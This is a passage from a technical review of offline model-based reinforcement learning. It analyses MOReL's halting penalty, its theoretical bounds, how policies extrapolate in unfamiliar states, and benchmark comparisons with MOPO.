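The theorem also assumes that the deployment environment is the one that produced the recordings. Suppose the model is perfect and a policy earns 1 at every step in training, for a value of 100. In deployment, a push that never happened during recording occurs with probability 0.01 at each step. The deployment environment therefore differs from the model by 0.01 at every step, which has the same effect in the proof as an α of 1%. The floor drops by 99.5, from 100 to 0.5.

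This drop can really happen. If the push sends the policy to a place where it earns −1 forever, its value satisfies

$$V=1+0.99\,\big[0.99\,V+0.01\times(-100)\big]$$

and V is about 0.50. If the policy instead gets back after a single step that earns −1, its value is about 98. Both policies had a training value of 100.

If the recordings include such pushes, the pushes are part of M and the theorem covers them. Kidambi and colleagues tested their policies in the same simulated tasks that had produced their recordings, so the close match between training value and real value doesn't show how the policies would perform under new disturbances.

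### Comparing the learned policy with the best one

A floor is of limited use if it is low for every policy. Corollary 2 therefore bounds how much the learned policy can lose relative to the optimal policy π*. Let E be the sum of the two error terms, ε_π the amount by which the planner misses the best value in the pessimistic MDP, and T* the optimal policy's hitting time in the real environment. The proof applies Theorem 1 twice:

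$$\begin{aligned}
J(\pi_{\text{out}},M)&\ge J(\pi_{\text{out}},\hat M_p)-E\\
&\ge J(\pi^*,\hat M_p)-\varepsilon_\pi-E\\
&\ge J(\pi^*,M)-\varepsilon_\pi-2E-\frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb E\big[\gamma^{T^*}\big]
\end{aligned}$$

The first line is the lower bound on the learned policy's value. The second holds because, in the planner's model, that policy's value is at most ε_π below that of π*. The third uses the other inequality to bound how far the halt lowers the value of π*.

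With a perfect model and a perfect planner, the possible loss depends only on how soon the optimal policy would enter the unknown region, and no longer on the learned policy's hitting time. If the optimal policy never enters that region, MOReL finds a policy that is just as good. If it enters after 100 steps, MOReL may lose up to 73 points. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same trade-off for pessimistic methods in general, which avoid regions with uninformative data even when the true value there might be high.

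The same three lines work for any policy in place of π*. Kidambi and colleagues apply them to the policy that collected the data. With enough recordings, every state-action pair this policy uses is known, so its hitting-time term is zero and MOReL performs at least about as well as the policy does. The rarer the rarest pair is, the more recordings their proof needs, which suits a finite set of states. In a task like Hopper, where states vary continuously, there is no rarest pair, so the result doesn't strictly apply.

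The MOReL experiments show how much the recorded data matters. With data from an untrained random policy, MOReL scored 2,354 in Hopper and 1,001 in Ant. With the same amount of data from a partly trained policy, it scored 3,642 and 3,663. The random policy averaged only 20 in Hopper, according to the table in Angelotti and colleagues, so MOReL scored far more than the policy that produced its data, but well below what it achieved with the better data.

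### A limit for every offline method

Proposition 4 shows that a cleverer algorithm can't remove this loss in general. Let ε be the discounted share of time that the optimal policy spends on pairs missing from the data. For any sufficiently small ε, there are an environment and a dataset for which every policy learned from the data alone satisfies

$$J(\pi^*,M)-J(\hat\pi,M)\;\ge\;\frac{R_{\max}}{4(1-\gamma)^2}\cdot\frac{\varepsilon}{\log\frac{1}{1-\gamma}}$$

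The published proof is loose with its constants, so the way the loss grows matters more than the factor of 4.

The environment is the corridor described earlier. Most runs start at the far end, where the recordings show how to collect the reward. A small fraction start at the near end, from which the optimal policy earns about 63 at γ = 0.99. Swapping the labels of the unrecorded actions changes which actions lead through the corridor but does not change the recordings. An algorithm must therefore return the same policy for every labelling, and under the worst labelling that policy rarely gets through. If 5% of runs start at the near end, it earns about 3 less on average than the optimal policy.

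*On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (2026) uses the same technique to prove a lower bound. Its environments differ only in the rewards of two actions that never appear in the dataset, so no algorithm can tell them apart from the data.

More recordings of the same kind don't help. Yin and Wang give the example of a clumsy doctor who only ever uses one treatment. The doctor's records contain no evidence about the alternatives, however many patients they cover. Recording the reward is not enough either. The corridor's recordings include the reward at the far end but not the way to it. *A Tutorial* (2025) states the general requirement that the data must cover the path the optimal policy takes to its reward.

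The coarser bound on MOReL's loss, which uses the share of time spent on unknown pairs, also grows as ε/(1−γ)² and differs from the bound in Proposition 4 only by constants and a logarithmic factor. Kidambi and colleagues therefore call MOReL nearly minimax optimal, meaning that no offline method can have a much better guarantee for the worst environment. Other methods may still do better in less difficult environments.

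The proposition also concerns policies that choose each action from the current state alone. A policy with memory could learn to get through the corridor during deployment, since it would need at most three tries in each state to find the action that leads onward. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* tests this idea on a choice between two slot machines. The recordings cover only one machine, which pays out half the time. An agent with a large enough penalty on uncertainty always plays that machine. An agent trained without the penalty, on a range of guesses about the other machine, tries it briefly and then keeps to whichever pays better. Over 100 plays, it earned slightly less than the agent with the penalty when the unrecorded machine was worse, and clearly more when it was better. Training with a halt would prevent an agent from learning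 this strategy, because the rollout would end the first time it tried the other machine.

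## How large must the penalty be, and what goes wrong if it is not?

The penalty must make halting worth less than carrying on, and the size needed depends on the task's rewards. If every step earns a positive reward, ending the rollout can be enough without any penalty. But when each step has a reward of −1, even a one-time penalty of 51 can be too small. The policy then learns to head for the unknown region, where the episode doesn't end in deployment. If the penalty is too large, the policy may abandon the task to avoid the region.

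The theory and the experiments use very different penalties. In Theorem 1, the penalty is R_max per step forever, which totals 100 after discounting when R_max is 1 and γ is 0.99. In their experiments, Kidambi and colleagues penalized the policy only once, by ending the rollout with a reward equal to the lowest in the dataset minus 50 for Hopper, or minus 100 for Ant. They chose these offsets from 30, 50, 100 and 200.

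A one-time penalty of c is equivalent to a penalty of (1−γ)c per step forever, so 50 corresponds to 0.5 per step at γ = 0.99. The offset has no fixed relation to R_max. If a task's rewards ranged from 0 to 3, the theoretical penalty would be 300, but the Hopper rule would give only 50.

### Hopper without a penalty

The Hopper test of different thresholds described earlier used a penalty of zero, so a rollout ended at the first unknown pair. Kidambi and colleagues trained each policy for 1,000 updates and averaged the returns over the last 100.

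| Threshold, as a multiple of the largest disagreement in the dataset | Return in the pessimistic MDP | Return in the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,315 | 2,082 |
| 0.2 | 2,480 | 3,244 |
| 0.5 | 3,075 | 3,360 |
| 1 | 3,543 | 3,596 |
| 5 | 3,246 | 3,028 |
| No halting | 3,656 | 2,810 |

With the strictest threshold, the pessimistic MDP underestimated the real return by 767 points. With the threshold set to the largest disagreement in the dataset, the gap was 52 points. With a threshold five times that large, the pessimistic MDP overestimated the return by 218 points, and without halting it overestimated by 846.

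The best of these returns, 3,596, is about as good as the returns with a penalty, which ranged from 3,535 to 3,724 across five Hopper datasets. In this task, ending the rollout was enough without a penalty.

Kidambi and colleagues say the return is low at the strictest threshold because abrupt endings make optimisation slow or noisy. A loose threshold makes optimisation easier, but the policy then exploits the model's errors. They recommend loosening the threshold if training stalls and tightening it if the pessimistic return is well above the real one, although an offline learner can't measure the real return.

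A penalty of zero is enough here because Hopper's rewards are mostly positive, so a policy that earns 1 per step loses up to 100 in future reward by halting. Kidambi and colleagues report that the size of the penalty mattered little in their locomotion tasks as long as it didn't become a bonus, but they don't settle whether this holds for other kinds of task.

Hopper's reward includes an "alive bonus", a constant that the robot earns for each step it stays up. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) removed this bonus from Hopper and two other tasks because it already rewards safety indirectly. The paper's method learns online with a learned model, and its absorbing states are failures such as falls, which incur a penalty of C at every step forever. A version with C set to 0 learned about as quickly but had more failures. Losing the reward for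 forward speed therefore deterred failures less on its own than with a penalty added, and the bonus may partly explain the zero-penalty result in Hopper.

### When halting pays

Many tasks have the opposite kind of reward. A designer who wants a robot to reach a goal quickly may give it a reward of −1 per step until it arrives. With γ = 0.99, never arriving gives a return of −100. Since the lowest recorded reward is −1, the Hopper rule sets the halting reward at −51. In training, a policy that can't reach the goal therefore gains 49 points by taking an unknown action immediately.

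A policy may halt even when it can reach the goal. The discounted step penalties for a trip of N steps add up to 100(1−0.99^N), which is 50.5 for 70 steps and just over 51 for 71. So the policy would head for the goal if it were at most 70 steps away, and otherwise for the nearest gap in the data. Without discounting, the limit would be 50 steps.

In deployment, the episode continues after the unknown action. The robot still loses 1 per step, now in a region where training gave it no reason to prefer one action to another. If it never gets out, its real value is −100, compared with a training value of −51. The floor from Theorem 1 then fails by 49 points, even if the model is perfect in the known region.

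A simple condition rules this out. Let h be the total value of halting, counted from the unknown step onward, and r_min the lowest reward the environment can give. Any real continuation earns at least r_min at every step, so halting is worth less than all of them if

$$h<\frac{r_{\min}}{1-\gamma}$$

For a single charge c, h is −c, and the condition becomes

$$c>\frac{-r_{\min}}{1-\gamma}$$

For a penalty of κ per step, the condition becomes κ > −r_min. In the example, c must exceed 100. Of the four offsets that Kidambi and colleagues considered, 30 and 50 would fail and 100 and 200 would pass. At γ = 0.995 the limit rises to 200, and only the largest offset would pass, by one point.

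The theorem's penalty, κ = R_max, only just reaches this limit. If ordinary rewards can be as low as −R_max, halting can give the same return as the worst continuation. The lower bound on return still holds in that case, but a policy facing that continuation gains nothing by staying out of the unknown region.

The lowest recorded reward is a reasonable estimate of r_min if the goal is to keep the policy from preferring the halt, because that only requires comparing halting with continuations in the known region. The lower bound on real return also depends on what happens in the unknown region. If a crash gives a reward of −500 and no recording contains one, a penalty based on recorded rewards can be far too small for that bound to hold.

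Zero-reward absorbing states fit the same condition. Yin and Wang can use one safely because their rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no continuation is worth less than zero. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* also sets the value beyond its trusted region to zero. Its method averages 80.8 on locomotion benchmarks, compared with 80.0 for MOBILE.

However, its theorem doesn't state that rewards must be non-negative, and the bound can fail without that condition. Suppose the best policy stays in the trusted region, where the model is perfect, and receives a reward of −0.5 per step, for a value of −50. The theorem's bound on the loss is then zero. But an untrusted action that gives a reward of −1 and ends the rollout has a return of only −1 in training, so the learned policy takes it. If the real environment then gives −1 per step forever, the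 policy's value is −100, a loss of 50.

One fix is to shift the rewards by adding 2 to each. This turns −1 into 1, so a halt worth zero now gives up a return of 100 instead of avoiding a return of −100. Such a shift doesn't change which policy is best in a task that never ends, but it can in a task with a real ending, because a robot that earns 1 per step until it reaches its goal has a reason to delay.

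### Penalties that guarantee avoidance

Making the halt worse than any real continuation doesn't guarantee that the policy will avoid it, because the policy can collect high rewards before halting. Suppose a fast gait earns 1 per step but leaves the data and halts after 100 steps, while a cautious gait earns 0.5 per step forever. With a discount factor of 0.99 and no penalty for halting, the fast gait is worth 63.4 and the cautious gait 50, so training produces the fast gait. A one-time penalty of more than 36.6 at the halt makes the cautious gait worth more.

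If the fast gait stays within the data for 300 steps instead, the penalty has to exceed 920. The theorem's penalty of 100 is far too small for that, but this isn't a flaw in the theorem, because the fast gait's training value is 90.2 even after the penalty, so it should earn a better return than the cautious gait. A designer who wants the robot to stay within the data has to set a larger penalty than return alone would justify.

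Thomas and colleagues derive a charge that is always large enough when the dynamics are deterministic. They call a state irrecoverable if every sequence of actions from it ends in failure, and they assume that failure then comes within H* steps. Before failing, the policy can earn at most r_max per step. A safe policy earns at least r_min per step forever. With both totals multiplied by 1−γ, the safe choice is therefore better if

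$$(1-\gamma^{H^*})\,r_{\max}-\gamma^{H^*}C<r_{\min}$$

which rearranges to

$$C>\frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H^*}}-r_{\max}$$

When H* = 0, this reduces to the earlier condition, C > −r_min. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the total penalty C/(1−γ) must exceed 10.6 if failure occurs within 10 steps, 173 if it occurs within 100, and about 15,100 if it occurs within 500.

The same argument applies to MOReL if we treat entry into the unknown region as the failure. MOReL's penalties of roughly 50 to 100 could then guarantee that the policy avoids the region only if it couldn't delay an inevitable entry for long. MOReL's good results in Hopper are evidence that entering the region late didn't earn a higher return than avoiding it in those tasks. They don't show that the penalty would prevent late entry in a task where it did.

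Thomas and colleagues also show how to apply the full penalty without simulating an endless halt. Their code ends the run at a failure and assigns the failed state a value of −C/(1−γ), with C recalculated from the rewards seen so far. Their safety proof for learned models requires that the set of predicted next states always include the true one, and that the agent plan for the worst state in the set. In the experiments, they averaged over the models' predictions instead, because planning for the worst made the method too cautious to explore well. The experiments therefore support the size of the penalty more directly than the proof.

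In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) prove a similar result for a single penalty applied at failure. If there is an upper limit on the time to an unavoidable failure, then there is a finite penalty above which every optimal controller avoids failure whenever it can. The required penalty grows exponentially with the time to failure, so a short-sighted learner may need a very large one.

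The penalty must be larger if failure doesn't end the run. With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and a failure after 10 steps, a penalty of 10.6 is enough if the run ends there. If the policy is penalized once and then continues to earn 1 per step, the penalty must exceed 110.6. Halting removes up to 100 points of later reward, so the explicit penalty can be smaller.

### When no policy is completely safe

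These results are weaker when events are random. Massiani and colleagues give an example in which a designer accepts a small risk of failure, and the best policy within that limit takes a risky action a tenth of the time. No penalty reliably produces this policy. The highest-scoring policy always takes the risky action if the penalty is below 10 and never takes it if the penalty is above 10. At exactly 10, policies score the same however often they take the risky action, including those that exceed the accepted risk.

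Thomas and colleagues outline an extension to random dynamics, but it doesn't work as written. They count an action as unsafe if its probability of eventual failure is at least p, even with the best later choices, and they assume that such an action leads to failure within H steps with probability at least q. Their formula for the penalty divides by qγ^H − p, which is negative because, as they note, q can't exceed p. If the maximum reward is positive, no positive penalty then satisfies the inequality from which they derive the formula.

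An action whose probability of failing immediately is slightly below p counts as safe, while one with probability p of failing much later counts as unsafe. Discounting reduces the penalty for the later failure, so raising the penalty can favour the unsafe action.

A finite penalty can work if there is a clear gap between safe and unsafe policies. *The Oversight Game* (2025), which models an AI agent and a human overseer, assumes that every unsafe policy breaks the safety rule with probability at least η. If asking for approval and overseeing together lower the reward by at most b per step, a penalty above b/((1−γ)η) rules out every unsafe policy. With b = 1, γ = 0.99 and η = 0.01, this threshold is 10,000. In practice there may be no such gap, because a neural network that chooses its actions at random can give a forbidden action any nonzero probability, however small.

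### When the policy avoids too much

A large penalty can also stop a policy from doing its job. Suppose walking earns 1 per step but carries a 0.1% chance at each step of a push into the unknown region, while standing still earns nothing and carries no risk. With a single charge c for entering the region, walking is worth

$$V=\frac{1-0.00099\,c}{0.01099}$$

At a charge of c = 100, the value of walking is about 82, so the robot walks. Once c exceeds about 1,010, that value is negative and the robot stands still. If the worst real outcome is −1 per step forever, a charge of 100 already covers it. Raising the charge to 1,100 would make the robot useless because it would no longer walk.

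This is consistent with the finding of Massiani and colleagues that larger penalties preserve optimality, because by "optimal" they mean the best controller among those that never fail, and here that controller stands still. They also warn that, in practice, very large penalties can hamper exploration and make the optimisation numerically unstable. Thomas and colleagues observed a milder drawback when they fixed C by hand. With larger values, the agent failed less often but learned the task more slowly.

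Ending an episode can cause excessive avoidance even without a penalty. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) studies policies that learn from a supervisor's emergency stops. The policy starts as an imitation of an expert and has no access to the task's true reward. The paper's method, RIFT, gives a reward of −1 for a stop and 0 otherwise, and penalizes the policy for departing from its starting behaviour. The supervisors were simulated experts.

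In one test on Lunar Lander, a task in which a simulated spacecraft has to touch down safely, the reward for stops was set to zero and each stop was treated as a termination. The policy learned to avoid stops and its success rate collapsed, although it had no reward for changing and should have kept its starting behaviour. This happened because a terminated episode earns nothing further, so the policy lost all the value it would have collected by continuing to act like the expert.

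Pronovost and colleagues therefore treat a stop as a truncation. If e is 1 when the supervisor stops the episode and 0 otherwise, the learning target at a stop changes from

$$y=-e\qquad\text{to}\qquad y=-e+\gamma\,\hat v(s')$$

The episode still ends, but the return now includes the estimated value of the next state, so the stop reduces it only by the stated penalty. Leaving out that value discourages stops only when the value is positive. If it were negative, leaving it out would encourage stops, for the same reason that a penalty of 1 per step encourages a policy to halt.

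Truncation doesn't give the policy a goal, though. In another experiment, the supervisor stopped the lander whenever it descended too fast near the ground. RLIF, an earlier method, trains the policy only to avoid stops, and its policy learned to stay away from the ground. RIFT's policy learned to land because staying close to the starting policy preserved some knowledge of the task. MOReL is less exposed to this problem because it trains on the task's own reward, but that reward has less influence as the halting penalty grows.

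Mistaken stops are another drawback of ending episodes. When the supervisor missed 99% of the steps that called for a stop, RIFT still succeeded 95% of the time. When random stops interrupted 99% of runs of normal length, success fell to 61%. The two error rates aren't directly comparable, but Pronovost and colleagues point out that a missed stop only weakens the signal, while a mistaken one also hides everything that would have come later. In MOReL, an overly strict detector likewise hides known and useful parts of a rollout.

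MOReL can't switch to truncation. The next state after an emergency stop is real, and the policy may have visited similar states in other episodes. But the next state after a MOReL halt would be a prediction that the detector has just rejected, so no data would support an estimate of its value. Using that estimate would bring back the overestimates that halting is meant to prevent. MOReL therefore has to terminate the episode, and its designer has to choose a penalty without knowing the value of the real continuation.

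## What does the policy do once deployment carries it into the unknown region?

The policy keeps acting. Its network turns any state into an action, and in the unknown region that action depends on how the network extrapolates. The halting penalty affects the action only indirectly. Nothing in the network stops the robot, slows it down or raises an alarm. The result can be a harmless wobble or a fall, depending on the task and on how far the robot has strayed.

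### How the policy gets there

Training with a halt discourages unfamiliar actions, but a deployed policy can still take them. The learned model makes small errors even in the region the detector classifies as known, so a gait that stays just inside the border in the model may cross it in reality. A slow drift can also cross the border. Kidambi and colleagues trained on rollouts of 400 or 500 steps, so a drift that needs 2,000 steps to reach the border would never have caused a halt in training.

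The robot can also enter an unfamiliar state by chance, for example by starting in an unusual posture. The benchmarks hardly test this. According to the Farama Foundation's documentation for *Hopper*, each episode starts with the torso at a height of 1.25, and each position and velocity varies randomly by at most 0.005. A person who sets a real robot down by hand will vary its posture far more.

Outside disturbances can also take the robot into the unknown region. A push moves it into an unfamiliar state at once, while a worn motor or a slippery floor changes what familiar actions do. MOReL's detector takes only the state and the action as inputs, so it still classifies an upright robot on ice as being in the known region, even though the model's predictions for it are now wrong. The first slip may then carry the robot out of that region.

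### Why a long run makes entry likely

Suppose a policy has a small chance p of entering the unknown region at each step. Its chance of entering at least once in N steps is

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

With p = 0.001, this probability is 9.5% for 100 steps, 63% for 1,000 steps and 99.995% for 10,000 steps. A robot that picks 50 actions a second takes 10,000 steps in 200 seconds.

The training objective gives this near-certainty little weight. For a constant chance p, the average of γ^T in MOReL's hitting-time term is

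$$\mathbb E[\gamma^T]=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}p(1-p)^t\gamma^t=\frac{p}{1-\gamma(1-p)}$$

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99 and a probability p = 0.001 of entering the unknown region at each step, the steps after entry carry about 0.09 of the total discounted weight. A policy that earns 1 per step before entry and −1 per step afterwards is worth about 82 out of a possible 100. Training would prefer it to a cautious policy that earns 0.8 per step and never leaves the known region, which is worth 80. Yet the first policy will almost certainly enter the unknown region within minutes.

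A larger discount factor would help. At γ = 0.999, the average of γ^T rises to 0.5, and the cautious policy wins easily. But the theorem's model-error term grows much faster than the values. With a model error of 1%, it rises from 198 points on a range of 200 to 19,980 points on a range of 2,000, so the guarantee is useless.

Very low entry rates are also hard to measure in training. A robot taking 50 actions a second would need an entry rate of about one in 430 million steps to have a 99% chance of staying in the known region for a whole day. MOReL's training in Hopper covers at most 10 million simulated steps, so even a rate ten times higher, one in 43 million, would usually produce no entries there.

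These figures are based on the same independent chance of entering the unknown region at every step, an assumption that suits random pushes better than a steady gait in an empty room. A policy can also enter the region without failing, since a strict threshold puts many harmless states there.

### What the network outputs there

*Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) points out that a neural network performs the same operation on unfamiliar inputs as on familiar ones, and so produces output just as fluently. Its output far from the training data depends largely on its activation function, the curve that each unit applies to its input. A ReLU unit outputs zero below a threshold and follows a straight line above it. A sigmoid unit follows an S-shaped curve that levels off at both ends.

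Rocha and colleagues trained small networks to compute x² from examples between −3 and 3. Outside that range, a ReLU network continues in a straight line at the slope it had at the edge. With a slope of about 6 at x = 3, it would output about 27 at x = 6, where the right answer is 36. The sigmoid network levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other.

*How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) reports the same straight-line behaviour in ReLU networks of many depths and widths. It began almost immediately outside the training range. A straight line fit the outputs along any direction from the origin with an R² above 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit.

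As a robot leans further, a ReLU policy would typically change its torques in proportion until the motors reach their limits. MOReL's policy network uses tanh units, which are rescaled sigmoids whose outputs level off at −1 and 1. The policy therefore applies a constant torque at each joint once the state is far enough out in any one direction, even if the robot leans further. That torque depends on which units have saturated.

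Extrapolation can also be correct. Xu and colleagues show that ReLU networks extend a linear rule correctly if the training data cover every direction. The errors were much larger when one input stayed fixed in the data or some inputs always had the same sign. In recordings of steady forward walking, the forward speed is almost always positive, so even a simple linear rule for keeping balance might extend wrongly to a robot shoved backwards.

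All these networks learned from examples of the right answer. A policy trained by policy gradient uses the same kinds of units, so its outputs should also continue in straight lines or level off, but the slopes and levels could be quite different.

### Falling back on an average

*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) reports a more reassuring pattern in image and text networks tested on eight datasets. As the inputs became less familiar, the outputs tended to move toward a constant, close to the best single answer the network could give without seeing the input. For a network trained with squared error, that best answer is the average of the answers in the training data.

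Their explanation is that unfamiliar inputs produce weaker signals in a network's later layers. The fixed offsets in each layer, called biases, then dominate the output, and in trained networks these offsets add up to roughly the best constant answer.

Whether that answer is cautious depends on the training task. In one experiment, networks could label an image or abstain. A correct label earned 1, a wrong one −4, and abstaining 0. One network learned to predict the reward of each option. With ten classes, any given label earns −3.5 on average, so a network that predicts the average reward for each option will abstain. This network abstained more often as the images got noisier. A standard classifier trained on the same images almost never abstained, because abstaining was never the right answer in its training.

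Like the standard classifier, a policy trained with a halt has no output that corresponds to HALT. It could at most fall back on some average action. For a car on a motorway, the average recorded action is to hold the wheel straight and maintain speed, which is a poor response to an unfamiliar obstacle.

It's also doubtful that MOReL's policies revert to an average. Kang and colleagues studied inputs with many dimensions, such as images, whereas Hopper's standard state has only 11 numbers. They found exceptions even among images. For example, when they added speckled noise to photographs of people, a network's estimates of their ages moved away from the average, perhaps because the uneven texture resembled wrinkles. They left imitation learning, Q-learning and policy gradient methods to future work.

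Rocha and colleagues suggest that outputs tend to settle near the average in networks with many inputs, normalization layers or outputs that must add up to 1, and tend to diverge in small regression networks without such limits. MOReL's small tanh network fits neither description well. The closest case is probably the sigmoid network that learned x², whose outputs levelled off at 20 and 23 rather than reverting to 3, the average of x² over the training range.

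Some offline policies ignore the state once it becomes unfamiliar. *Diffusion Policies for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Ada, Oztop and Ugur, 2023) tests this with a one-step task whose state is a point in a square. The right actions depend on which quarter of the square the point is in. The training states came from a small patch at the center, which covered 0.25% of the area but included a corner of every quarter.

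In experiments by Ada and colleagues, a standard diffusion policy, which generates an action by gradually removing noise from a random one, reproduced the overall mix of recorded actions but didn't match them to the state. A second policy, which also had to reconstruct the state from its internal features, sorted the quarters correctly across most of the square but found only one of the two right actions in each. Adding state reconstruction also helped on a real robot arm, where the training states covered 4% of the area tested. Neither policy used halting or a learned model, so the results apply to MOReL only by analogy, but they show that two policies trained on the same recordings can behave very differently in states the recordings don't cover.

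### How one bad action leads to the next

In a task with many steps, a poor action changes the next state. If that state is even less familiar, the next action is likely to be worse. A simple model of a leaning robot shows when this leads to a fall.

Let x measure how far the robot leans from its usual gait, and let the known region end at x = 1. Left alone, the lean grows by 20% per step. The policy applies a correction u:

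$$x_{t+1}=1.2\,x_t-u(x_t)$$

In the known region, the policy has learned u = 0.5x, so the lean shrinks by 30% per step. Beyond x = 1, the outcome depends on how the network extrapolates. Suppose the motor can't supply a correction larger than 1.

| Correction beyond x = 1 | After a push to x = 2 | After a push to x = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 0.5 | Back in the known region in 7 steps | Lean keeps growing |
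| Continues as 0.5x, up to the motor's limit | Back in 2 steps | Back in 5 steps |
| Drops to 0 | Lean keeps growing | Lean keeps growing |

Halted training gives all three policies the same score, as it did with policies A and B. In deployment, the policy whose correction stays at 0.5 recovers from any lean below 2.5 and falls from any lean above it. The amount by which the lean exceeds 2.5 grows by 20% per step and is 38 times as large after 20 steps (0.4 seconds at 50 actions a second).

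This model is favorable to the policy because the correction always points in the right direction. A real network's action can also get worse with distance, or a different kind of action may be needed, such as a step to the side.

Tests of single actions miss this build-up, but a maze experiment by Ada and colleagues includes it. A simulated ball has to roll to a goal, and the dataset has no recordings from three circular areas, one of which contains the goal. The diffusion policy trained by offline reinforcement learning scored 13 on this dataset and 189 on a standard one for the same maze. The version that also reconstructs the state scored 35, though its results varied widely between training runs. Removing the recordings near the goal also removes the evidence of a reward there, which explains part of the drop regardless of how the policy acts in unfamiliar states.

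MOReL's own experiments contain no comparable test. Kidambi and colleagues didn't push their robots or start them in postures missing from the data.

### Which benchmarks end when the robot falls

The benchmarks differ in what happens after a serious mistake. A Hopper episode ends when the torso drops to a height of 0.7 or leans more than 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) in either direction. Otherwise it ends after 1,000 steps. These rules come from the version 5 documentation. MOReL used version 2, but the Farama Foundation lists no change to the limits between the two versions.

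*Learning to Locomote* reported that Walker2d and Ant can also end early. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* guide describes a range of heights outside which the Ant robot counts as "unhealthy". HalfCheetah "never terminates", according to the foundation's *Half Cheetah* page, and runs until the 1,000-step time limit even if the cheetah lands on its back.

HALT describes some tasks better than others. A standard Hopper recording can't show what happens after the robot leans 12 degrees, because the episode is already over. If a simulated rollout enters the unknown region by leaning that far, HALT ends it roughly as the real task would. In HalfCheetah, the real task continues after a fall, and a policy that can get the robot back on its feet earns more reward than one that can't.

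Even the tasks without early endings are short. Hopper takes an action every 0.008 seconds, so a full episode of 1,000 steps lasts 8 seconds. A policy with a 0.001 chance of entering the unknown region at each step would finish more than a third of such episodes without entering it.

### What MOReL's scores suggest

If halting leaves policies unprepared for what follows a mistake, MOReL should do relatively badly in HalfCheetah, and its published scores fit this prediction. Kidambi and colleagues compared it with MOPO, a method from the same year that lets rollouts continue and deducts more reward where the model's predictions are less certain. The datasets came from D4RL, a public benchmark on which a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100.

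| Source of the recordings | Hopper: MOReL | Hopper: MOPO | Walker2d: MOReL | Walker2d: MOPO | HalfCheetah: MOReL | HalfCheetah: MOPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random policy | 53.6 | 11.7 | 37.3 | 13.6 | 25.6 | 34.4 |
| Medium policy | 95.4 | 28.0 | 77.8 | 17.8 | 42.1 | 42.3 |
| Training history of a medium policy | 93.6 | 67.5 | 49.8 | 39.0 | 40.2 | 53.1 |
| Medium and expert policies | 108.7 | 23.7 | 95.6 | 44.6 | 53.3 | 63.3 |

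MOReL wins on all eight Hopper and Walker2d datasets, where a fall ends the episode, and loses on all four HalfCheetah datasets. It leads by an average of 55 points in Hopper and 36 in Walker2d, and trails by an average of 8 in HalfCheetah. One of the four losses, 42.1 to 42.3, is practically a tie.

The pattern also appears in comparisons with other methods. CQL uses no learned model and lowers the estimated values of unfamiliar actions. It beats MOReL on all four HalfCheetah datasets but on only two of the other eight. On an older set of 20 datasets, MOReL has the best score on 12 of the 15 from Hopper, Walker2d and Ant, but on none of the five from HalfCheetah.

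This evidence is only suggestive. HalfCheetah is the only one of these tasks without an early ending, so something else specific to HalfCheetah could explain all the losses. Its body, its rewards and the settings Kidambi and colleagues used for it differ from Hopper's. For example, they trained its dynamics networks for ten times as long and made them twice as wide.

The comparison with MOPO has further problems. Kidambi and colleagues copied MOPO's scores from the MOPO paper instead of running both methods under the same conditions. They also tuned MOReL's settings using returns in the real simulator. The two methods use different algorithms to improve the policy, and MOReL's rollouts are far longer than MOPO's. Any of these differences could favour different methods in different tasks.

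Even if the early endings explain the pattern, a halted policy might score worse because it acts badly after entering the unknown region. Or it might avoid the region too carefully and miss faster gaits that are worth trying in a task where a fall isn't final. Final scores can't separate these explanations.

A proper test would compare policies trained with a halt against policies trained on rollouts that continue past the border, in a task with and without an early ending, while keeping the datasets, learned model, policy optimiser, rollout length and amount of tuning the same. Hopper suits this test because its terminate_when_unhealthy setting can turn off the early ending. The test would need version 5, since earlier versions kept giving the bonus for staying upright even to a robot that had fallen.

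The test should also include pushes of increasing strength. For each policy, it should record how often the robot enters the unknown region, how often it gets back, and how much reward it earns after entry. If halting harms recovery, policies trained with the halt state should return to the known region less often after the same push, and they should lose more reward as a result when the early ending is off. If MOReL's scores reflect its optimiser or tuning, the two kinds of policy should perform about equally in every condition, because both would use the same optimiser and tuning.

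## What changes if imagined episodes continue under a graded penalty?

If an imagined episode continues past the border of the data, the policy can learn to come back. Its actions in the unknown region lead to different predicted states and so earn different returns, which lets training favor the actions that lead back. This works only if rollouts reach the region and the learned model correctly predicts the way back. Graded penalties have done well on benchmarks and on a real four-legged robot, but there seems to be no direct test of whether they teach recovery.

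### Paying for uncertainty at each step

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, replace the halt with a deduction from the reward:

$$\tilde r(s,a)=r(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a)$$

Here u(s,a) estimates how wrong the learned model is about that state and action, and λ sets the penalty per unit of error. The rollout continues from whatever next state the model predicts, however uncertain the prediction. It therefore incurs a larger penalty at every step far from the data and only a small one once it is back.

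MOPO has a lower bound like MOReL's. If the model is wrong about a step, the error in the policy's predicted value is the difference between the average value of the predicted next state and that of the real one. When all values lie within a range of width W, this difference is at most W times the total variation distance between the predicted and real distributions of the next state. Setting λ to γW covers the error if u is never smaller than that distance. The policy's value with the penalty is then no higher than its value in the real environment.

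With rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.99, W is 200 and λ is 198. (The paper's formula gives 99, which is too small by a factor of 2 under its own definition of total variation distance.) A model error of 1% at every step then costs 1.98 per step, or 198 in total, the same as MOReL's model-error term. But MOReL's theorem uses the worst error anywhere in the known region, while MOPO's counts the errors along the policy's own rollouts. The learned policy's real value is at least

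$$J(\pi,M)-2\lambda\,\epsilon_u(\pi)$$

for every policy π, where ε_u(π) is the discounted sum of u along that policy's rollouts in the model.

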